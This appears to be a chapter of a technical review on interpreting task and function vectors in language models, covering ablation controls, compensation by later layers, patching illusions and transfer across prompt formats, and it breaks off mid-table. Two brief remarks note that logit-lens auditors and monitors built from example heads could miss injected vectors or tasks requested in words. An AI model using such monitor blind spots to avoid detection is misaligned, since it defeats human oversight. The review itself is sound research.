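Wang and Veitch's results with random heads mean that a successful edit doesn't show where a task is located. Six checks catch most errors in interpreting such an edit: control heads, injection, ablation, new inputs, a different corruption or metric, and a test of a rival explanation.

### Random and matched heads

Removing almost any set of heads lowers accuracy somewhat, so a drop alone is weak evidence that those heads carry the task. The simplest control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen heads and repeat this several times. If removing 20 chosen heads lowers accuracy by 30 points and removing 20 random ones lowers it by 25 (invented numbers), only 5 points of the drop depend on which heads were chosen.

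Random heads can be an unfair comparison. Function vector heads cluster in the middle layers, while a random sample covers the whole network, so a difference in effect may come from depth. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) controls for depth by removing the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer and comparing the result with that of removing the same number of random heads from each layer.

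The chosen heads may also have a second role that explains the damage. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. The top 2 per cent of each kind hardly overlapped, and in seven models they had no heads in common. Even so, each kind typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other kind's measure.

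Removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. The researchers then repeated the test but kept every head that ranked in the top 2 per cent for function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot. Earlier studies may therefore have credited induction heads with an effect that came from a few heads with both roles.

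### Injection for sufficiency, ablation for necessity

Injecting a vector tests whether it causes the model to perform the task or only carries a trace of it. The test is worth running even when the answer cannot be decoded from the model's layers, since *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors can still steer the model in such cases.

Ablation catches a different error, which is to assume that a head does the task because its activity looks right. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* gives a clear example. The task is to continue an abstract pattern, such as "cup cup cup lamp cup cup cup", where the next word is "lamp". The researchers scored every head in 17 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, in three ways:

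- The brain score compares a head's outputs with electrical brain activity recorded from people doing the same task. It is high if pairs of patterns that produce different brain activity also produce different outputs.
- The concept score is high if a head's outputs for one pattern stay alike across English words, German words and symbols, and across answer formats.
- The patching score is the average indirect effect.

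They also scored heads by which symbols the heads attend to. "Repetition heads" attend more to symbols that recur, and "novelty heads" attend more to the symbol that appears only once. For each ranking, they zeroed heads from the top down and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from zeroing the same number of random heads.

| Heads ranked by | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
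|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Attention to repeated symbols | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Attention to the symbol that appears once | At most 0.3 points | – |

In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy only from 71.5 to 63.5 per cent. Removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50, probably because a large random sample includes some heads that the model needs. Removing just the 125 heads with the highest patching scores lowered accuracy below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Someone choosing heads by where they attend would probably have picked the novelty heads, because the symbol they favour is the answer in five of the eight patterns and is where people tend to look.

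The repetition heads show why ablation results also need careful interpretation. Removing 130 of them from the same model lowered performance by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from the outputs of later heads with 100 per cent accuracy. The repetition heads help with the task, but apparently not by supplying the information that identifies the pattern.

The study matched its random controls for number but not for layer, so depth may explain part of the differences. A small loss could also mean that other heads compensated.

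### When other components compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers respond when an earlier one is disrupted. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one layer's attention heads with outputs from other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the original answer's logit.

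This separates two quantities that an ordinary ablation combines. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the logit. The total effect also includes the response of later layers:

fall in the logit = direct effect lost − amount restored by later layers

Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70 per cent of the loss. Some of it came from another attention layer. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit and do so less when it is already lower. This MLP response also hides the damage, but it does not replace the missing computation.

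Researchers had suspected that such backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found them in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause. Their experiment removed whole attention layers in one model on one kind of prompt, so the 70 per cent figure should not be used to correct results for single heads in other settings. Researchers should measure what later components do after an ablation, and remove suspected backups together with the original component.

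Later layers can also counteract earlier ones in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found this between neighbouring layers in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma but not GPT-2. The cosine between the vectors that two neighbouring layers wrote was about −0.2 on average. If the two vectors are equally long, the second layer removes a fifth of what the first wrote. Changing the strength of one layer's output changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion, so ablating a layer also removes some of that correction.

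In Llama 3.1 8B, these corrections were especially common at line breaks, colons and other punctuation, where researchers usually extract task vectors. Part of what a head writes there may last only one layer. Patrawala and colleagues did not test function vectors, but their result is a good reason to measure both what a head writes and its effect on the answer.

### New inputs, another corruption, another metric

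Testing on new queries exposes heads that scored well only by luck. Testing on new tasks is harder to pass, because heads chosen for antonyms may do well on new antonyms but not on other tasks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* uses 26 tasks to choose the function vector heads and 19 others to measure the damage from removing them.

A result may also depend on how the researcher made the corrupted prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared replacing the key words with similar ones, such as "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum", and adding random noise to the vectors for the key words. When they patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the effect of patching peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise. This peak was two to five times as high as the one with replacement, which was barely visible. A claim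 that the model recalls facts in those layers would therefore look well supported with noise but doubtful with replacement.

In the names task on GPT-2 small, the two methods also picked out different heads. Noise made one early head seem harmful, although earlier work had shown that this head helps by detecting the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes activations outside their normal range, and they recommend replacement. They do not dismiss results obtained with noise. On some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak.

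Changing the metric can reveal errors too. The names task has two known heads that lower the right answer's score. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts by replacement, they found both heads by measuring the difference between logits, but only one by measuring probability. Measuring probability can miss a harmful head because corruption has already brought the right answer's probability close to zero, leaving it little room to fall.

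Two metrics can share a name but measure different abilities. "In-context learning" can mean accuracy on few-shot prompts, or how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Function vector heads matter more for few-shot accuracy. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads matter more for the second measure, though the gap narrows as models grow. Much of the disagreement over which heads drive in-context learning comes from these different definitions.

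### Does the vector only promote likely answers?

A function vector might raise the probability of a few common answers without carrying the task. To test this, Todd and colleagues searched for new vectors that, when converted directly into word probabilities, nearly match the function vector on its top 100 words, and for others that match it on all 50,000 or so words in the vocabulary. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in GPT-J.

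| Task | Original vector | Top 100 words matched | All words matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The fall from 48.2 to 4.8 per cent shows that the antonym vector does more than promote its top words. This may not be true of every task. For capitals, a vector matched on 100 words kept more than two thirds of the original vector's accuracy, although this score varied a lot between runs.

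Matching every word restores most of the antonym score, as the last column shows, but this does not establish that the vocabulary carries the task. A vector in GPT-J has only 4,096 entries, so matching 50,000 word probabilities exactly would leave very little freedom in choosing those entries. The search then comes close to rebuilding the original vector, including whatever it contains besides the word probabilities.

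The test does not rule out that the vector may give later layers only the type of answer needed, such as a French word, with the specific answer computed afterward. Converting the vector directly into words would not reveal this, because the conversion skips those layers.

Dong and colleagues suggest why likely answers appear in the task vector. In their simplified models, one part of the hidden state holds the inputs and another holds the answers, so a task vector contains a blend of the example answers, which the final layer converts into words. If real models do something similar, finding answer words in a vector is not evidence that the vector merely lists them. This explanation fits the capitals task better than the French task, since GPT-J's vector for French converts into meaningless fragments.

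### Vectors that pass the usual checks but do another task

Comparing tasks with the same possible answers helps distinguish a task's rule from its type of answer. A 2026 experiment, published as a forum post, did this with months in Llama 3.2 3B. Each task moves a month forward by a fixed number, so a shift of three turns March into June. The researchers built function vectors from attention heads for all twelve shifts (0 to 11) and repeated this with prompts whose examples used only some of the months.

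The vectors passed three common checks:

- **Competence:** the model could do the tasks when it had examples.
- **Stability:** vectors from two separate halves of the prompts pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.98.
- **Effect:** injection raised accuracy. Even with the most misleading vectors, average zero-shot accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.26.

When the researchers read the model's wrong answers, they found that many of the vectors made it name a month next to the one in the query, whatever the intended shift. To measure this, they calculated a margin, the share of right answers minus the share of neighbouring months. They left out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, where the right answer is the same month or a neighbour. A margin of +1 means the vector always does the intended task, and −1 means it always gives a neighbour.

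| Months in the examples | Different months per prompt | Few-shot accuracy on the hardest shift | Margin after injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Nine | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

The misleading vectors scored better on the competence check, since few-shot accuracy was higher for every set with a negative margin than for either set with a positive one. They also scored better on the stability check, with cosines of about 0.99 compared with 0.98 for the full set. The average accuracy of 0.26 is weak evidence of progress, because a set of vectors that succeeded only on shifts of 0, 1 and 11 would score 3/12, or 0.25.

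The researchers tried 672 combinations of settings for the misleading vectors, and none gave a positive margin, so a poor choice of injection layer does not explain the failure. The examples contained the necessary information, because the model did the right task when given them, even on months that they did not include. The extracted vector must therefore have missed something that the model used.

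In the experiment, the researchers set their test thresholds once with random numbers and once with real vectors whose labels they had shuffled. The random threshold was about 150 times lower than the shuffled one in two tests and 100 times higher in another, so real vectors from other tasks are a safer control than random numbers.

The result covers one small model, one family of tasks and one way of building vectors. Hendel's method could not serve as a comparison because its vectors failed on the middle shifts even with all twelve months. The researchers attribute the failure of four sets to the small number of different months per prompt, but those were also the sets made up of consecutive months, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations. It does show that a higher average score is not enough to identify the task a vector carries. Counting the answers that fit the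 most likely rival task needs no extra runs of the model.

### Patching a direction that is normally dormant

The last trap concerns methods that patch along a single direction, such as distributed alignment search. Makelov, Lange and Nanda, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

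Unit 1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 could change the output but is dormant, because it is always zero. Only unit 3 carries the signal from the input to the output.

Suppose the current input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5. Patching unit 3 changes the output from 1 to 5, and so does patching along the direction midway between units 1 and 2. Unit 1 differs by 4 between the runs, and the second patch adds half of this difference to each of units 1 and 2. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The increase comes entirely from unit 2, which has no effect on the output in a normal run.

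Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the names task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass information about the order of the names to later heads, which use it. The MLP in layer 8 seems to contribute almost nothing. The researchers nevertheless learned a direction inside this MLP that appeared to carry the order, and compared it with one learned in the residual stream just after the MLP. The table gives the average percentage fall in the model's preference for the right name, measured in logits. A fall of more than 100 per cent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

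| What the researchers patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three results roughly agree. The disconnected part there is the part that the three main heads that use the order cannot read. In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and patching everything slightly strengthens the right answer. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions cannot affect the output, which leaves a lot of room for disconnected variation.

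The researchers tested the direction on names, objects and sentence templates that they had not used in training, but this did not reveal the error. They could still find an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. A random MLP has not learned to represent the order of names, so the direction's effect there must come from the method.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues argue that information in a real network will usually vary partly along directions that do not affect the output, so a good direction can have a disconnected part too. In the small network, even unit 3 has one, because raising it by 2 and lowering unit 2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they removed this part, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the output changed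 by only 20 per cent as much as before.

That figure depends on the direction's length. Removing the disconnected part shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues use it at its reduced length. If it is scaled back to length 1, as the original definition of patching requires, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, so the test does not distinguish the two directions in this small network. In GPT-2, the test gave clearly different results for the MLP and the residual stream.

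Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They also show that measuring the percentage fall in the model's preference can mislead. If a patch lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 in a choice between two names, the preference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction may only mean "give the other answer".

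Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to an answer, so one that shifts the preference halfway is important even if it rarely changes the answer. That is reasonable for a real component, but it doesn't show that this one is real. In practice the two sides agree about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues also found the order of the names in the residual stream, where their patch produced the intended answer about 70 per cent of the time, and hardly at all in the MLP. They disagree mainly about what to call a direction that works when the component around it does not.

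### Matching the claim to the evidence

| Wording of the claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The hidden state contains information about the task" | A probe that works on new inputs |
| "The vector makes the model do the task" | Injection on new queries, with vectors from other tasks as controls and a count of answers that fit a rival task |
| "The vector carries more than likely answers" | Much lower accuracy from a vector that promotes the same words |
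| "The model relies on these heads" | More damage from removing them than from removing random heads in the same layers |
| "These heads do not matter" | Little damage from removing them, and no compensation by later components |
| "The model represents the task along this direction" | Changed answers on varied new inputs, and similar results from patching the whole activation |
| "These are the heads that carry the task" | Evidence that the model relies on them, and a search that finds no other set that works as well |

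## Whether findings hold across tasks and prompt formats

Most task vectors described so far come from short lists of examples with one-word answers. If such a vector carries the task "give the opposite", it should also work when the task appears as a multiple-choice question, in French or as a written instruction. Two papers from 2026 tested this and seem to disagree. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson) found that function vectors for the same concept are nearly at right angles when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf) found that vectors taken from one wording of a question work on other wordings with little loss.

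### Heads that follow the concept

Opiełka and colleagues used seven concepts, including antonyms, synonyms, past tenses and the effects of causes. They put each concept into three formats: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, 1,050 in total.

They ranked attention heads by average indirect effect, as Todd and colleagues did, and also by representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. The second ranking works as follows for each head:

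1. Save the head's output at the last token of every prompt.
2. Compute the cosine between the outputs for every pair of prompts.
3. Label a pair 1 if both prompts use the same concept and 0 if they don't, whatever their formats.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the cosines and the labels. This is the head's concept score.

In an invented example, four prompts cover antonyms and past tenses, each in an open-ended and a multiple-choice version, which gives six pairs of prompts. A head scores 1 if its outputs have a cosine similarity of 0.8 for pairs with the same concept and 0.1 for all other pairs, but −0.5 if the pairs with a similarity of 0.8 are instead those with the same format. A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads.

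The table shows how many heads the two rankings share. The last column is the number that two random sets of 100 heads would share on average.

| Model | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 100, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2 |

In Llama 3.1 70B, the ten heads that most affect the answer include none of the ten whose outputs best follow the concept. However, the top 100 heads in the two rankings have at least about three times as many in common as would be expected by chance.

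The difference between formats appears even within the same heads, so it doesn't arise because the model uses different heads for each format. Three heads in Llama 3.1 70B ranked in the top ten for patching in all three formats, yet even their outputs were nearly at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The difference also doesn't arise because multiple-choice answers are letters, since the vectors still grouped by format when the model had to answer with the word itself.

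### What the vectors do to "salty"

Opiełka and colleagues compared the vectors' effects on prompts with three antonym examples, then two English-to-French examples, then a query. Without intervention, the model usually answers in French. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave "sa", the start of "salé", a 49 per cent probability and "sweet" 2 per cent. The table shows which tokens gained most when the researchers added an antonym vector from each format.

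| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet", so the French function vector carried both the concept and the language. The multiple-choice vector mainly made the model start an answer such as "(d)". Vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the model towards French almost as strongly as vectors from French prompts, so they may partly carry a general signal to use a foreign language.

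Concept vectors were more consistent, but they had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. They seem able to strengthen a concept already in the prompt, while a function vector can introduce one. The heads with the most abstract outputs are therefore the wrong ones to choose for making a model do a task.

### Changing the wording of a question

Nadaf tested 12 tasks with eight templates each. The antonym templates include "The opposite of {X} is", "antonym({X}) =" and "What is the antonym of {X}?". For each template, Nadaf computed the mean difference at the last token between 15 prompts with examples and 15 without, then added this difference to prompts in the other seven templates. This gives 56 ordered pairs of templates per task, or 4,032 across all tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

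The results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B are typical:

| Task | No vector | Vector from the same template | Vector from another template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Country to capital | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| English to Spanish | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Past tense | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Plurals | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Synonyms | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Across the six models, changing the template reduced performance by 0.02 to 0.06 on average. Switching from a question to a formula-like template reduced it no more than switching between two questions.

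How well a vector transferred to other templates depended mostly on how well it worked on its own. In the same Llama model, the vector from "{X} has the opposite meaning of" scored only 0.10 on its own template, while the one from "Given the word {X}, the antonym is" scored 0.92. The correlation between a vector's scores on its own template and on others was 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the model.

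These scores are somewhat generous. Nadaf reports the best result over all layers and injection strengths, and for most tasks counts an answer as right if it appears anywhere in the next few tokens.

### Why the two results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Opiełka and colleagues | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | Sum of the outputs of a few heads | Hidden state with examples minus hidden state without |
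| Change of format | Language, or open-ended to multiple choice | Wording of an open-ended English question |
| Prompt that receives the vector | Examples of two competing tasks | A question that points to the task in words |
| Measure | Cosine, and change in the next token's probability | Accuracy within a few tokens |

How the task vector is built probably matters a great deal. A sum of head outputs includes whatever those heads produce for that prompt format, regardless of the task. Nadaf's subtraction removes much of this format-related output because both averages use the same template.

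Function vectors from two formats can be nearly orthogonal and still share a concept part. Suppose, as an invented example, that every function vector has a format part of length 3 and a concept part of length 1, with different parts at right angles to one another. The antonym vectors from two formats are then (3, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 1, 0), and their cosine is 1/10 although their concept parts are identical. Antonym and past-tense vectors from the same format, (3, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 1), have a cosine of 9/10, which matches the average of 0.90 that Opiełka and colleagues report for function vectors from the same type of question. Near-orthogonality across formats is therefore good evidence that format dominates these vectors, but it doesn't rule out a smaller part that the formats share.

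Their own patching results suggest that the formats do share something useful. Replacing one head's output in a corrupted open-ended English prompt with its average from multiple-choice prompts raised the right answer's probability by as much as 0.23. Patching the other way raised it by at most 0.02. A vector from one format can thus help in another even when the two formats' vectors point in very different directions, at least for some formats. Nadaf also found that cosine similarity is a weak predictor of transfer. Once the task was known, adding it explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in accuracy.

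The prompt that receives the vector also matters. "The capital of {X} is" already states the task, so the vector needs to supply less information about it. Without a vector, the base Llama model scored only 0.08 on capitals, though it probably knew them. It may have continued with a description of the country or city instead. In that case, the vector might mainly make the model answer directly with a name.

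On balance, the two results are compatible. Nadaf's conclusion that the vectors carry a "style-invariant" instruction holds for different wordings of a short English question, a much narrower claim than invariance to format. Neither paper tested moving mean-difference vectors between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, which would distinguish between the explanations.

### Steering towards an answer that cannot be decoded

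Nadaf expected steering to fail when the model's hidden states didn't contain the answer. To check this, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the hidden state at an earlier layer. Nadaf counted the answer as decodable if, in at least one layer, its first token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in more than 10 per cent of cases, and counted steering as successful if accuracy exceeded 10 per cent.

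Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 passed both the steering test and the lens decoding test, ten passed only the steering test, three passed only the lens test, and one failed both. The clearest case of steering working where the lens failed was capitals in the base Llama model, where steering reached 88 per cent with the best template, while the lens decoded the answer at most 5.6 per cent of the time.

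Nadaf concludes that the vectors contain an instruction to compute something, which later layers carry out. In support of this, converting the vectors themselves into words gave mostly meaningless fragments, even for vectors with over 90 per cent accuracy. Todd and colleagues had found the same for some tasks in GPT-J.

The lens might have failed because earlier layers store the answer in a different form, so Nadaf tried two stronger decoders. The first, a tuned lens, rescales and shifts each entry of the hidden state to resemble the last layer's before decoding it. It recovered the answer in only one of 14 cases (the paper counts ten cases elsewhere). The second was a small neural network, trained on hidden states for 80 per cent of the input words and tested on the rest. Nadaf compared it with a control network trained on randomly reassigned answers, since a network can score well just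 by learning which answers are common.

By this standard, the network recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. These are some of the results, as the share of queries with the right answer in the top ten:

| Model and task | Logit lens | Trained network | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 instruct, first letter | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 base, capitals | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 base, first letter | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
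| Mistral instruct, object colour | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Mistral instruct, synonyms | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The other five cases, which Nadaf describes as invisible to every decoder, are weak evidence that the information is absent. Three involve naming an object's colour, a task with only about eight possible answers, so any decoder that lists the colours will have the right one in its top ten. A fourth involves synonyms, where nearly every word has a different answer and the network may never have seen the right one in training. The network also scored 0.00 on plurals in Gemma, even though the plain logit lens reached 0.80 to 0.90.

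A more basic problem with the ten cases is that the decoders were applied to runs without the vector. In seven of the ten, the model gave the right answer less than 10 per cent of the time in such runs, so there was little reason to expect the answer in its hidden states. The other three all involve naming a word's first letter. Without a vector, the instruction-tuned Gemma named the right letter in 41 per cent of cases, but the lens showed it in only 8 per cent, even at the last layer, where the lens gives the model's own next-token prediction. The gap must come from how the two are measured, since the accuracy score counts the letter anywhere in the next three tokens, while the lens covers only the next one.

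Reading the hidden states after injection is a better test. In the base Llama model, the logit lens still found the right capital in at most 7.8 per cent of cases, though the same difference in scoring may explain some of this. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, injection raised the lens's success on object colours from 1 to 92 per cent. An auditor who relied on the lens to detect injected vectors could therefore miss some, but the experiment doesn't establish that the vectors work through channels no decoder can read.

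### Instructions and examples

Replacing the examples with a written instruction changes the prompt more than any of Nadaf's templates do. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city" and compared them with vectors from examples. They used 50 of Todd's datasets and kept the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt. To make the corrupted prompts, they replaced the instruction with unrelated text.

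The instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 in the best models, but they came mostly from different heads. The two sets of 20 heads shared seven in the Llama 3.2 3B models and four in the Llama 3.1 8B models. Chance would give fewer than one, so the two mechanisms partly overlap.

Pham and colleagues found two mostly different sets of attention heads that both worked for the same instructions, so different heads don't necessarily mean different mechanisms. The same kind of redundancy could explain some of the difference between the heads found with instructions and those found with examples.

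Davidson and colleagues tested the heads more directly by building mixed vectors. They averaged the outputs of the heads that ranked highest for instructions on prompts with examples, and the outputs of the heads that ranked highest for examples on prompts with instructions. Both mixtures did worse than the normal vectors, but the loss was usually smaller for the instruction heads than for the example heads. Heads chosen because they had no role in either kind of prompt gave no benefit. The researchers infer that instructions rely on heads that play a minor part in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

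Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either one. The two may carry complementary information, but part of the benefit comes from the stronger intervention, since for some models adding the same vector twice helped about as much.

Post-training appears to create much of the instruction mechanism. In OLMo 2, vectors from examples worked at every stage of training, but vectors from instructions improved after fine-tuning on sample answers and again after training on human preferences. In three base models, an instruction vector taken from the fine-tuned version worked nearly as well as in the fine-tuned model itself, so the base models could evidently use a good instruction vector before they could produce one.

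Davidson and colleagues point out that function vectors didn't reveal a common representation, but that one could still exist. If an auditor builds a monitor from the example heads, it might miss the same task when a user requests it in words.

### When one vector is not enough

The tasks in these comparisons are simple enough to describe in a few words. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, tested 3,096 more varied tasks based on a public collection of instructions. They extracted Hendel's kind of task vector from seven examples in Llama 3 8B. A language model then scored the answers from 0 to 10 for format and for correctness.

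Layer 15 of 32 worked best, but even there the average correctness score was below 3. Format scores were higher, so the vector often led to the right kind of answer with the wrong content. Some tasks with long answers succeeded. The model translated a sentence about a novel into French almost correctly, though it wrote "this book" for "the novel". It also turned "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water".

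Two of the tasks that the model failed with the vector required a separate label for each item. When asked to categorise "Banana, Pen, Shark", the model with the vector repeated the three words in various orders. With examples in the prompt, it labelled them as a fruit, a writing instrument and an animal. When asked to label the parts of speech in a sentence, the model with the vector repeated the sentence.

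The vector might contain everything needed for such tasks but with too much noise, or some of the information might be elsewhere. To test this, Tikhonov and colleagues used a task with a fixed sequence of steps, in which the language model reads a description of a car and writes the car's colour, city and model in JSON. They compared one vector, injected at the arrow before the answer, with a series of vectors, each taken from the matching position in an example's output. The table gives the average probability of the right token over 100 descriptions.

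| Next token | No vector | One vector at the arrow | Vector from the matching position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The label "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The label "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The rows for labels are weak evidence, because the labels are the same in every example and the hidden state may already contain the next word. The rows for values are much stronger evidence. A state taken just before "green" in the example helped the model write "red" for a red car, so it must have carried something like "give the colour" rather than the colour itself.

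This suggests that the model prepares each step shortly before carrying it out. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* also supports this view. A classifier could identify the task from hidden states throughout the prompt, including states that could not transfer the task to a new prompt. A hidden state can apparently encode which task is under way without making the model ready to carry out the next step.

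A task may require two vectors even when the answer is short. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) trained a pair of vectors for questions about images in the model Idefics2. One vector improved the choice among possible answers. On two benchmarks, it raised the share of questions for which the right answer was the most probable of these by 10 and 14 percentage points. Yet with that vector alone, the model output the right token only 0.3 and 10.5 per cent of the time, because the most probable next token was usually not an answer. The other vector was needed to make the model answer. A vector can therefore carry useful information about the task even if the model's accuracy with it is low.

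### Negation

Even a one-step task can be difficult for a vector. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested GPT-J and Qwen3 4B on two tasks, finding the negating word in a sentence and finding its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the negating word is "not" and the scope is "call customer service often".

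The test included only sentences that the model had answered correctly when given ten examples. The best vectors preserved about 90 per cent of the right answers for the negating word in GPT-J and 80 per cent in Qwen3. For scope, they preserved between 0 and 50 per cent, depending on the model and the form of the answer.

Length may partly explain the poor results on scope, since copying out the scope takes several tokens, but the vectors also did poorly in GPT-J when the answer was only the scope's last word. The success with negating words also needs some caution, because the dataset contains only "not", "no" and "n't", and a simple baseline found them about as often as the models did with examples. A vector that encodes "copy the word 'not'" would do well without carrying much information about negation.

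Hendel's vectors generally worked better for scope than function vectors did. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that this is because Hendel's method replaces the hidden state instead of adding to it.

### Familiar tasks and new ones

Antonyms, capitals and past tenses all appear many times in a language model's training data, so the examples may only need to identify a task that the model can already do. In Nadaf's experiments, the vectors tended to work best on tasks that the model could already do to some extent without them, with a correlation of 0.72 to 0.87. A truly new task may require something else.

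Yan, Yang and Zhong, in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied this difference in small transformers they trained from scratch. In one experiment, each sequence consisted of rolls of a loaded die, and the task was to work out how that die was loaded. They also used linear regression and Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before.

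For dice seen in training, the hidden state is approximately

h ≈ overall average + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + … + (part for the current token)

where each θ is the task vector for one die. The weights β sum to one and closely follow the probability that each die produced the sequence. As an invented example, suppose the model knows two dice, a fair one and one that lands on six half the time, and considers them equally likely. After a single six, the probability that it is the loaded die is ½ / (½ + ⅙) = 0.75. The hidden state should then contain 0.75 of that die's vector and 0.25 of the other's. When Yan and colleagues changed the weights directly, the model's predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture, so the weights affect the output.

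A mixture of familiar dice can't represent every new die. In further experiments, three common tasks supplied 90 per cent of the training sequences and a varying number of rare tasks supplied the rest. When there were few rare tasks, the model treated a new die as a mixture of known ones, but when there were many, it learned to predict from the sequence itself, for instance from how often each face had come up. The information it used for this lay in directions nearly at right angles to the task vectors.

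The researchers removed each set of directions in turn to test whether the two sets have separate functions. The table shows the percentage of the benefit from context that the model lost each time. A figure above 100 per cent means the model did worse than with no context.

| Experiment | Task-vector directions removed: common tasks | The same: new tasks | Other directions removed: common tasks | The same: new tasks |
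|---|---|---|---|---|
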